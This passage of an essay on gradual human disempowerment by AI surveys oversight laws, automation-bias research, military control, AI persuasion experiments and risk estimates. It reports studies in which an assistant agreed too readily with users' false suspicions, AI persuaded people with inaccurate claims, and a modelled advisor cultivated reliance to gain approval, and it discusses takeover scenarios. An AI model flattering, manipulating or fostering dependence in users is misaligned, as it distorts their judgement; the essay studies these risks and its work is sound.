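SB 947 would not save the purchasing manager's job. The company's owners could decide to automate purchasing and dismiss her themselves, and a human would have made both decisions. The law protects workers from careless dismissal by software, which is valuable, but it doesn't make employers need them.

A companion law, SB 951, may be more useful for tracking gradual disempowerment. From January 2027, when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, the employer must report how many workers are losing their jobs, what work they did and what technology is replacing them. The state will publish summaries. These wouldn't track decisions that people no longer make, but they would be much more direct evidence of jobs lost to automation than national employment figures.

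### Europe's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of decision. It sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including some that employers use to choose staff, banks use to assess borrowers and judges use to research the law. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and authority.

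The AI Act also requires developers to help overseers watch for "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. California's law has no requirement that specific. But the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, where handing decisions to machines could be most dangerous.

Most of these duties are not in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready, and wanted to reduce the burden on business. The delay gives companies more time to build their operations around AI before anyone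 has to show that people can overrule it, though it doesn't mean Europe will abandon the rules.

### Does human review work?

Both laws rely on human reviewers to tell when an AI system's decision is wrong, but the evidence suggests that people often can't.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans. Each scan came with a rating presented as an AI system's, and some of these ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A shortage of experienced staff would therefore make human review even weaker.

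In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI system, and to worsen them when the AI system was better. If this pattern holds, human review will improve many decisions at first and then make them worse as AI improves. A hospital might then have to choose between keeping doctors in charge and making fewer mistakes.

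Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also warned that a human signature can make a faulty system look acceptable. He wants agencies to prove, for example by testing, that oversight works before they adopt a system.

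Human review may still work. The radiologists could not have known that somebody had planted errors, and an employer could use such errors to train its reviewers as well as to test them. It could also ask reviewers to reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's, although this would take more time. A law that required a minimum score on such tests would be a stronger safeguard than one that required only a signature.

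Another reason to keep people in charge doesn't depend on how accurate they are. In a lecture published by the newsletter Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee speaking in a private capacity points out that citizens don't lose their rights because a neighbour has better judgement, and sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change this. For some decisions, such as who goes to prison, many people would probably accept a few more mistakes to have a human judge they could question and hold responsible. They might be much less willing to accept more mistakes in reading breast scans. Rules that require human decisions are therefore more likely to survive in courts and parliaments than in hospitals.

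### Human control of weapons

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use a Soviet false alarm to argue for human control of weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and didn't report an attack to his superiors. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could leave room for this kind of disobedience.

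Armed forces are under intense pressure to delegate decisions to AI. If one side's drones choose targets in a second while the other's wait a minute for an officer's approval, the slower side may lose. Fujimoto and Benz expect military leaders to conclude that refusing to adopt better AI would be irresponsible.

They also see a way to reach an agreement. Each country might insist that its enemies keep people in control, because people may hesitate or show mercy when a fully automated system may not. This alone gives a country no reason to keep its own officers in charge, but each side could agree to do so in exchange for the other doing the same. The case for this bargain would be strongest for nuclear weapons, where an accident would hurt everyone and a few minutes' delay might be worth accepting.

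Checking that the other side complies is the hard part. Under a 1987 treaty that banned some Soviet missiles, inspectors measured the neutrons that warheads gave off to tell banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. A country could show inspectors an officer with a button, then connect the software directly to the weapons after the inspectors left. Countries have also failed for decades to agree on how to verify the ban on biological weapons, partly because the same laboratories can do both peaceful and military work.

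A government could keep humans as police and soldiers so that they could refuse to help a president who tried to stay in office after losing an election. Foreign rivals put less pressure on a country to automate its police than its armed forces, so it could more easily keep human police even if other countries did not.

### Faster and more representative government

Drago and Laine worry that AI could help presidents and ministers act much faster than the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. If a court takes two years to rule against an illegal policy, the ruling may come too late. Drago and Laine therefore want faster courts and legislatures, along with tighter rules on campaign money and corruption.

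Faster government decisions could push courts to delegate their own work to AI. Suppose ten judges hear 2,000 appeals a year against government decisions, or about one each per working day. If the government then uses AI to make ten times as many decisions, and appeals rise in proportion, each judge will have about nine cases a day. The state can appoint 90 more judges, or it can let AI draft the rulings for the ten judges to sign. Using AI is far cheaper, but it turns the judges into the kind of reviewers who miss most mistakes. A proposal for faster courts therefore needs to include money for more judges or a limit on how many decisions the government may automate.

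Other proposals try to make governments better informed. Talk to the City, a project of the AI Objectives Institute, collects people's opinions in much more detail than an ordinary poll. AI could also track which companies lobbied for a law and what they changed in it. Kulveit and colleagues would add tools for forecasting and bargaining, and rules that keep laws simple enough for people to understand without a machine's help. They also mention AI delegates, similar to the AI representatives Greenblatt proposes.

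*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. They don't need campaign donations and can't seek re-election, so companies have fewer ways to influence them. But if an assembly learns about a complicated subject mainly from AI systems, whoever controls those systems may affect the result more than any lobbyist could.

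Kulveit and colleagues also worry that giving voters more direct power could leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture, which would be another case of burden shifting. If AI-written content persuades most people that nobody should ever switch off an AI system, a direct democracy would adopt that view faster than a parliament would.

Better procedures also can't replace rulers' original reasons for listening to citizens. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) describes democracy as historically unusual and the product of particular conditions that may not last. If governments listen to voters mainly because they need them, they will find it easy to ignore a better voting system once that need is gone. Democratic reforms would therefore do the most good if they came early and helped people win other safeguards that would be hard to reverse later, such as a public fund or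 a ban on automated police.

### A programme that rejects pauses

Drago and Laine share much of Kulveit and colleagues' diagnosis, but they oppose a pause. They argue that locking down, pausing or centralising AI would put enormous power in a few hands and so help bring about the outcome they fear. They point to PauseAI's plan for a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. The largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, exceeds that threshold. They compare such bodies to communist parties that promised to give up power after the revolution but never did.

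Drago and Laine would remove the need for a pause by making AI disasters less likely. For example, governments could pay for large programmes to detect new viruses early, make software harder to hack and keep AI systems under control. Drago and Laine expect people to demand a lockdown after a catastrophe, so they see such programmes as protecting liberty as well as lives.

Their objection is strongest against a plan that would make almost every developer ask one authority for permission. It is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which would closely monitor only fairly large training runs, though it would also restrict research. They also want institutions to need people for longer, which is one of the main things a pause would provide.

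Drago and Laine hope to keep workers economically valuable by changing what developers build. AI could be a tool that makes a worker more productive or an agent that replaces her. If a purchasing manager can do twice as much with a good tool, she becomes more valuable to the company, and nobody has to force it to keep her. This would be the most attractive safeguard because it would work with competition instead of against it. In April 2025, they expected it to be feasible for some years because AI was still poor at long tasks.

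That window now looks shorter. Drago and Laine relied on a trend from METR in which the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months, so AI would need almost seven years to handle month-long tasks reliably. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months. At that rate, the same progress would take a little over four years, finishing by the middle of 2029. Companies have also put great effort into agents. Drago and Laine accept that tools which help workers are not a permanent solution, but they argue that temporary solutions can be worth having. If AI keeps improving this fast, however, people may not have time to build the other safeguards, and a pause would give them more.

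### Do safeguards need as much coordination as a pause?

The main objection to these safeguards is that countries that accept them may fall behind, which is why Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. Anyone who rejects a pause because governments will never cooperate therefore has to explain why safeguards would not need the same cooperation.

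Drago and Laine describe a historical parallel from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study of how competition shapes states. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so societies with a small, well-armed elite won wars and power became concentrated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and inequality fell. States that fought less effectively tended to lose, so in both cases people could not simply choose the kind of society they preferred. AI could favour unequal societies again if it let a government be rich and strong without needing most of its people.

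Competition doesn't always force countries to be alike. Denmark collects well over two-fifths of its national income in taxes and the United States about a quarter, and both are rich. Denmark can afford this partly because it spends much of the money on schools, health and childcare, which help people work. A tax that supported people whose work nobody needed would bring no such return, so modern welfare states may be an unreliable guide to whether countries could sustain one. But they do show that a country can spend heavily on what it values and still prosper.

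How much coordination a safeguard needs depends mainly on how much it slows companies and armies down. A country could probably ban AI systems from owning property on its own, because the ban would hardly slow them. It could probably also set up a public fund alone, since a fund can own shares without changing how a company works. Charges for removing human sign-off and rules that require human approval slow companies down much more, so they need wide agreement or a large home market. The safeguards that are easiest to keep mostly protect people's income and legal rights, while those that protect their control over decisions are the hardest to keep. Human police and judges are perhaps the most important exceptions.

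As AI improves, going without it also means giving up more. In the hammer game, a charge of 5 works because a company gains only 4 by removing sign-off. If better software raises that gain to 12, the charge has to exceed 12, and a taxed company loses more business to an untaxed rival. A halt to training would slow this increase, so the same safeguards would need less international support during the halt.

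A halt involves fewer parties than a tax on delegation and is easier to verify, but it depends more on everyone joining. If one capable country keeps training better models, the others may soon have to compete with those models and may abandon the halt. By contrast, a country that keeps human judges and pays its citizens a dividend gets most of the benefit even if its neighbours do neither, at least until the disadvantages of being different become too great to bear.

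## How could human judgement and culture be protected?

Most of the economic and political safeguards depend on voters to pass them and defend them later. Suppose the hammer company's former purchasing manager asks an AI assistant whether a tax on automated firms would hurt her town, and then votes as it suggests. Her vote is still her own if the assistant helped her work out what she thinks, but if it flattered her or steered her towards what its maker prefers, her vote may express someone else's judgement even in a perfectly run election.

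People may not notice that they are gradually losing control over decisions. Boudreaux says in an interview with RAND that the loss might feel like a convenience or even a relief.

### What people already hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when the study came out. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

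Some researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't match her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort her beliefs by telling her that the forest is only scrubland, her value judgement by pressuring her to rank economic growth above wildlife, or her action by drafting a public comment for her that doesn't say what she thinks.

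A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for distortion. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". An assistant that confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe, as would a user who handed over decisions in many parts of life. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, so the results are rough estimates:

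- **Severe potential for distortion.** This was most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000.
- **Signs that distortion had happened.** The model found these for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. It found none for value judgements. It could only detect cases that users revealed in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.
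- **Differences between topics.** About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software.

These percentages are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The assistant seldom made things up in these conversations. More often, it agreed too readily with users' suspicions, for example by telling people who thought they were being stalked that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". Other users asked it for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Some later regretted this and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

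Users tended to like the conversations the study flagged. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted, or judged, against their own values. The share of conversations flagged also rose during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was because the assistant, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

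If companies train AI on such ratings, they may teach it to distort people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had the scoring model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random, so the scoring model didn't make the problem much worse, but it also didn't pick better answers that were available.

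The study doesn't compare AI's advice with what people would otherwise have got from friends, horoscopes or websites, so it can't show that AI has made anyone's judgement worse overall. Its connection to gradual disempowerment is also indirect. Sharma and colleagues expect that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win business with work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want. But Sharma and colleagues also say that gradual disempowerment could happen without much distortion of individual judgement.

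### How well AI persuades

Claude's users mostly asked for the agreement they got, but companies and governments could use AI to change people's minds on purpose. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people. The team comes mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

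In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
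|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

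AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

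The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. AI increased donations by about 21p per person and the canvassers by about 7p.

When 2,782 people rated the policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on the ratings was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of AI or humans on donations. One conversation therefore has little lasting influence on most people. Nobody yet knows whether talking to the same assistant every day would maintain or increase the effect.

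### Why people may stop ignoring bad advice

The manager's freedom to ignore her assistant's advice may not protect her, because that freedom can weaken over a long relationship. Oberman (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*.

Let *ε* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round of advice, the new share is

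(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *δ* is how quickly reliance fades and *η* is how strongly the latest message builds it. Suppose someone follows the advice 10% of the time at first, with *δ* at 0.02 and *η* at 0.08. She follows it 17% of the time after one round, 56% after ten and 71% after twenty, and eventually settles at 80%. If the messages then stop building reliance, she needs about 34 rounds to get back to 40%.

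If the system is rewarded for approval in each round, building reliance increases its total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's example, the system's best strategy is to just answer questions in a session of fifteen rounds, but to cultivate reliance in a session of sixteen. A test based on short conversations could therefore miss the problem.

In the model, an externally imposed cap on how much behaviour the advice can direct would limit the loss, and clearing the system's memory often enough would remove its incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither remedy would undo the effects of past advice. These results are theoretical, and the model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, as they often do with good advice.

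### Friction

Software designers usually try to remove every delay, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, told CBS News that "strategic friction can be good" because it draws attention to things people would otherwise overlook.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI makes people worse at supervising it. An AI agent asks for permission so often that its user starts approving requests without reading them. Because the agent does the work, the user also loses the skill needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, when she observed that operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine gets better.

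Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers and make sure they keep using their skills. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?* describes a pause in which users must give their reasons before approving an important step. The hammer company could ask its manager to write down why a large steel contract is worth signing, and have her place orders without AI one day a month.

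Mitchell and colleagues argue for these measures but report no trial of their own. Some evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with AI help. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were just given the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The experiment was also too short to show whether friction preserves a skill over several years, which matters more for gradual disempowerment.

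The persuasion study tested a different kind of friction by slowing down the AI instead of its user. This removed the AI's lead over the debaters, but the AI was still as persuasive as the best human group in the study. A company that made its chatbot slow and terse would probably lose customers to one that didn't, just as the hammer company would lose orders by keeping human sign-off.

### Training people to resist

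*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes teaching people to resist AI's influence by letting it fool them in small, safe ways. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire's 1961 inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weakened argument helps people resist a stronger one later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Komissarov teaches his courses alongside an AI voice assistant. Students begin by trusting AI too much, then discover its mistakes for themselves and learn when to accept an answer, check it or ask an expert.

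He says that nobody has tested this against distortion by AI, and his own evidence is informal observation of students. In the best related trial, which was about misinformation, researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos explaining tricks such as scapegoating and false choices. Viewers got better at recognising manipulation, and each view cost about $0.05.

This may not carry over to AI, because the videos teach people to recognise manipulative techniques, whereas the AI in the persuasion study won mostly by making many factual claims, which people can only judge by checking them. A warning may not be enough either. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. A useful trial would teach people about AI persuasion,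 have an AI system try to persuade them a month later, and compare them with people who were not taught.

### Norms

People could also come to disapprove of handing certain tasks to AI. The Decoder's *Study warns* reports that Kulveit and colleagues include cultural norms among their proposed limits on AI's influence. For example, people might disapprove of a judge who has AI write her rulings, anyone who lets software run a company unsupervised, or a friend who has AI write a letter of condolence.

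Norms against using AI can survive even when machines are much better than people. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet players still treat using one during a game as cheating. But chess federations enforce that rule on both sides, and players don't lose customers by playing without a computer. A norm against AI-written condolence letters could also last, because people don't compete to send them, whereas a norm against companies using AI for purchasing would have to survive competition between those companies.

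In the Social Europe essay *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik makes a similar point about individuals. He argues that AI's immediate benefits are so tempting that people need to commit themselves to limits to protect their abilities over time. He thinks employers, professional communities and governments have a role in this, as well as AI companies. No trial shows that such norms work, and it would be hard to run a trial on a whole society.

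### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone furthest in turning these concerns into law. Its rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction came into force on 15 July 2026. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency, damage users' real relationships or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions.

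Just Security reports that providers must tell every user that they are talking to AI, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

The ban on excessive catering is aimed at the agreement that Sharma and colleagues found to be the most common source of distorted beliefs. The specific duties are less likely to protect people against persuasion. Conversations in the first three persuasion experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, so a reminder after two hours would have come far too late. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

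In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They want regulators to consider users' mental state and to require risk tests before a service launches. The available accounts of the rules include no data on whether dependency has fallen, and a few months would be too short to tell.

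### Are people entitled to the convenience?

Someone who gladly lets AI write her messages may reasonably object that this is her own business. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their users' ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. They also don't count every lost skill as a harm, because a driver with satellite navigation doesn't need to know how to navigate by the stars.

Relying on AI can be sensible even if it sometimes makes mistakes. *The Machine Answers, The Human Is Blamed*, from the newsletter onepercentrule, reports an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which people answered 45.8% of questions correctly on their own, 71.0% with accurate AI and 31.5% with faulty AI. At those rates, using AI raises the average score if the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, its users score about 69% on average, so friction that made them ignore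 it would leave most of them worse off.

The case for protecting judgement therefore can't rest only on AI's mistakes. One reply is that people can't consent to a distortion they don't notice. The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs suggest that many don't notice. This justifies telling people about the distortion, and perhaps banning deliberate manipulation, but not forcing people to write their own messages.

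A second reply is that some decisions affect other people. A judge who signs whatever AI drafts stops using judgement that she partly owes to the people in her court, so an employer or a legislature may fairly require her to practise without AI. This argument is much weaker for private life, which is also where the study of Claude found the highest rates of potential distortion. The most defensible safeguards there are probably ones that people choose for themselves, such as setting an assistant to ask for their opinion before it gives its own.

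### Who would police the culture?

China's rules also show how measures meant to protect people can be used to control them. The list that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that incites the overthrow of state power or the socialist system, or that harms the nation's honour. An inspector who reads conversations to look for dependency can also look for dissent. The list does not limit the government's own use of persuasive AI. People who rely on such a state to protect their judgement are therefore relying on an institution that may have its own reasons to shape what they think.

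Leaving everything to the market would not avoid this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. Even if everyone had access to the same AI, its supplier would influence both sides of a debate.

Governments could reduce the danger by regulating how AI systems behave rather than what they say. For example, they could limit the length and speed of messages in political campaigns, ban training AI on users' approval alone, or require developers to publish how often an assistant simply agrees with people. None of these rules would require an official to decide which opinions are harmful. The rules should bind ministries as well as companies, and independent courts should hear complaints. A government could still favour its friends by inspecting one company's chatbot and ignoring another's,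 but it would have much less power over culture than a ban on harmful ideas would give it.

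## How much should gradual scenarios change policy priorities?

A government that took gradual disempowerment seriously would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Money that pays for better tests of human reviewers can't also pay for alignment research, and a minister who spends a year negotiating a halt has less time to set up a public fund. People who worry about AI often sum up their views as a probability of catastrophe. That probability isn't enough to decide how to divide the money, because two people can agree on it and expect quite different catastrophes.

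### Two people who agree on the total

Suppose Maria and Paul each put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%. Maria assigns 18 of the 20 percentage points to sudden scenarios, such as a takeover by misaligned AI, and 2 to gradual ones. Paul assigns 8 points to sudden scenarios and 12 to gradual ones. Each can fund one of three programmes that cost the same. All the numbers in this example are invented, including those for how well the programmes work.

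| Programme | Cut in sudden risk | Cut in gradual risk | Maria's total falls by | Paul's total falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 30% | 10% | 5.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Pause | 25% | 15% | 4.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Safeguards | 2% | 25% | 0.9 points | 3.2 points |

For example, alignment research lowers Maria's total risk by 5.6 points (30% of 18 points plus 10% of 2 points), from 20% to 14.4%.

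Maria should clearly fund alignment research, which does over six times as much for her as safeguards do. Paul should fund a pause, but the choice matters less for him because his best option is only about a fifth better than his worst.

If someone assigns *g* of the 20 points to gradual scenarios, the programmes lower the total by these amounts:

- alignment research: 6 − 0.2*g*
- a pause: 5 − 0.1*g*
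- safeguards: 0.4 + 0.23*g*

Alignment research comes first when *g* is below 10 points, a pause comes first from 10 to about 14, and safeguards come first above that. Safeguards overtake alignment research at about 13 points. So someone who thinks most of the danger is gradual might still do best to fund a pause.

### What if the programmes work differently?

Nobody has measured how well any of these programmes would work against gradual disempowerment. The next table shows how far Paul's total would fall under different assumptions.

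| Changed assumption | Alignment research | Pause | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| A pause does nothing about gradual risk | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| An early, lasting halt cuts gradual risk by 30% | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Alignment cuts gradual risk by 30%, as much as sudden risk | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Alignment raises gradual risk by 10%, because firms delegate more | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
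| Safeguards are half as effective against gradual risk | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Safeguards also cut sudden risk by 10% | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Neither alignment nor a pause affects gradual risk | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Alignment research ranks first for Maria in every row, but Paul's first choice changes repeatedly. If he believes the critics who think alignment would largely solve the problem, he should fund alignment research, even though he expects most catastrophes to be gradual. If he believes the advocates of an early halt, he should fund that. He disagrees with both groups about what the programmes do, and a more precise estimate of gradual risk would not resolve that disagreement.

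Safeguards are Paul's sole top priority only in the last row, where alignment research and pauses do nothing about gradual disempowerment. Even in that row, safeguards come first only if someone assigns more than about 10.6 of the 20 points to gradual scenarios. Anyone who wants to move most of the money to safeguards therefore has to argue both that the other programmes barely reduce gradual risk and that gradual risk makes up more than half of the total.

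The example also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Paul might think that the gradual outcomes he expects, in which many people live comfortably but have little influence, would be on average a quarter as bad as a sudden catastrophe. His 12 points would then count as 3. Under the original assumptions, alignment research would be worth 2.7 points to him, a pause about 2.5 and safeguards 0.9, so he would make the same choice as Maria.

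### Two estimates of gradual risk

Few people have published a separate probability for gradual scenarios. In 2024, Andrew Critch, who wrote *TASRA* with Stuart Russell, estimated a chance of about 35% that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% to a slower process that would also end in extinction, which left a 15% chance of survival.

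The slower process resembles *TASRA*'s production web of automated firms, and ends when pollution, resource depletion or war kills everyone. Critch expected about 40 of the 50 points to fall between 2030 and 2040. He thought 1% to 10% of people would willingly tolerate this process because they were short-sighted, disliked humanity or saw AI as its rightful successor. He also thought these people would gain power along the way. He based this view partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which are some evidence about AI developers but not much about everyone else.

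Davidson's guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is far lower. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no probability for either, so his guess can't be converted to a percentage without further assumptions.

Scaled to a total of 20 points, Critch's figures would put nearly 12 points on gradual scenarios, about the same as Paul. If we compare Davidson's scenarios only with misalignment, his ratio would put a little under 2 points on them, about the same as Maria. Some of the gap exists because Critch and Davidson classify the same futures differently. For example, a few owners might use obedient AI to run an economy that no longer feeds anyone else, then die out themselves a generation later. Critch's 50% would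 include this, but Davidson would probably count it as concentration of power, at least until the owners lost control.

Both figures also depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that AI progress is uninterrupted. A war over chip factories or an international halt to AI development could interrupt it. Someone who expects either should lower their estimate of the risk of gradual disempowerment, even if they find the mechanism convincing.

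### What the surveys asked

Surveys have reached many more people, but they usually combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50% when asked a similar question before it began. They had chosen to attend, so the comparison mainly shows how much the answer depends on who is asked.

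A newer survey has the same problem. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives a median of 25%, a mean of 34% and a range from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count people as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as we know them were gone. Two respondents who expected the same future could therefore have given very different answers.

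Estimates also depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated. A commenter on the survey puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists individual estimates from 46% to 99.9%, warns that many experts give no time frame and mean different things by "doom".

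It would be more useful to ask people to suppose that a catastrophe has happened and say what kind it was. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* did this in 2021. It offered 135 researchers five scenarios and an "other" option, and 75 of them divided their probability among these. But the survey is five years old, and by design it did not cover how to respond to the scenarios.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of AI risks. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing other people's. The experts estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, first if nobody took new measures and then if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

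| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races to develop AI | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought measures would cut the danger from AI races by more than half but the danger from centralised power by only about two-fifths. One of them called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it. This fits the worry that competition and concentrated wealth are hard to fix with technical measures. But each expert may have pictured quite different measures, because the survey described them in a single sentence.

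These percentages include more than existential catastrophes, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a million deaths was enough to count. We also can't add up the gradual-sounding risks, because a single event could belong to several of them. The closest match to gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI. The experts gave all 24 risks, including this one, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures.

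The survey may also understate slow harms. Saeri and colleagues note that experts can more easily picture a security disaster crossing their thresholds than a gradual change in society doing so. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity but eighth when the experts chose the risks that worried them most. Five years may be too short for people to lose much influence. The survey also didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, or at what cost, which is what Maria and Paul most need to know.

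### Where would extra money do most?

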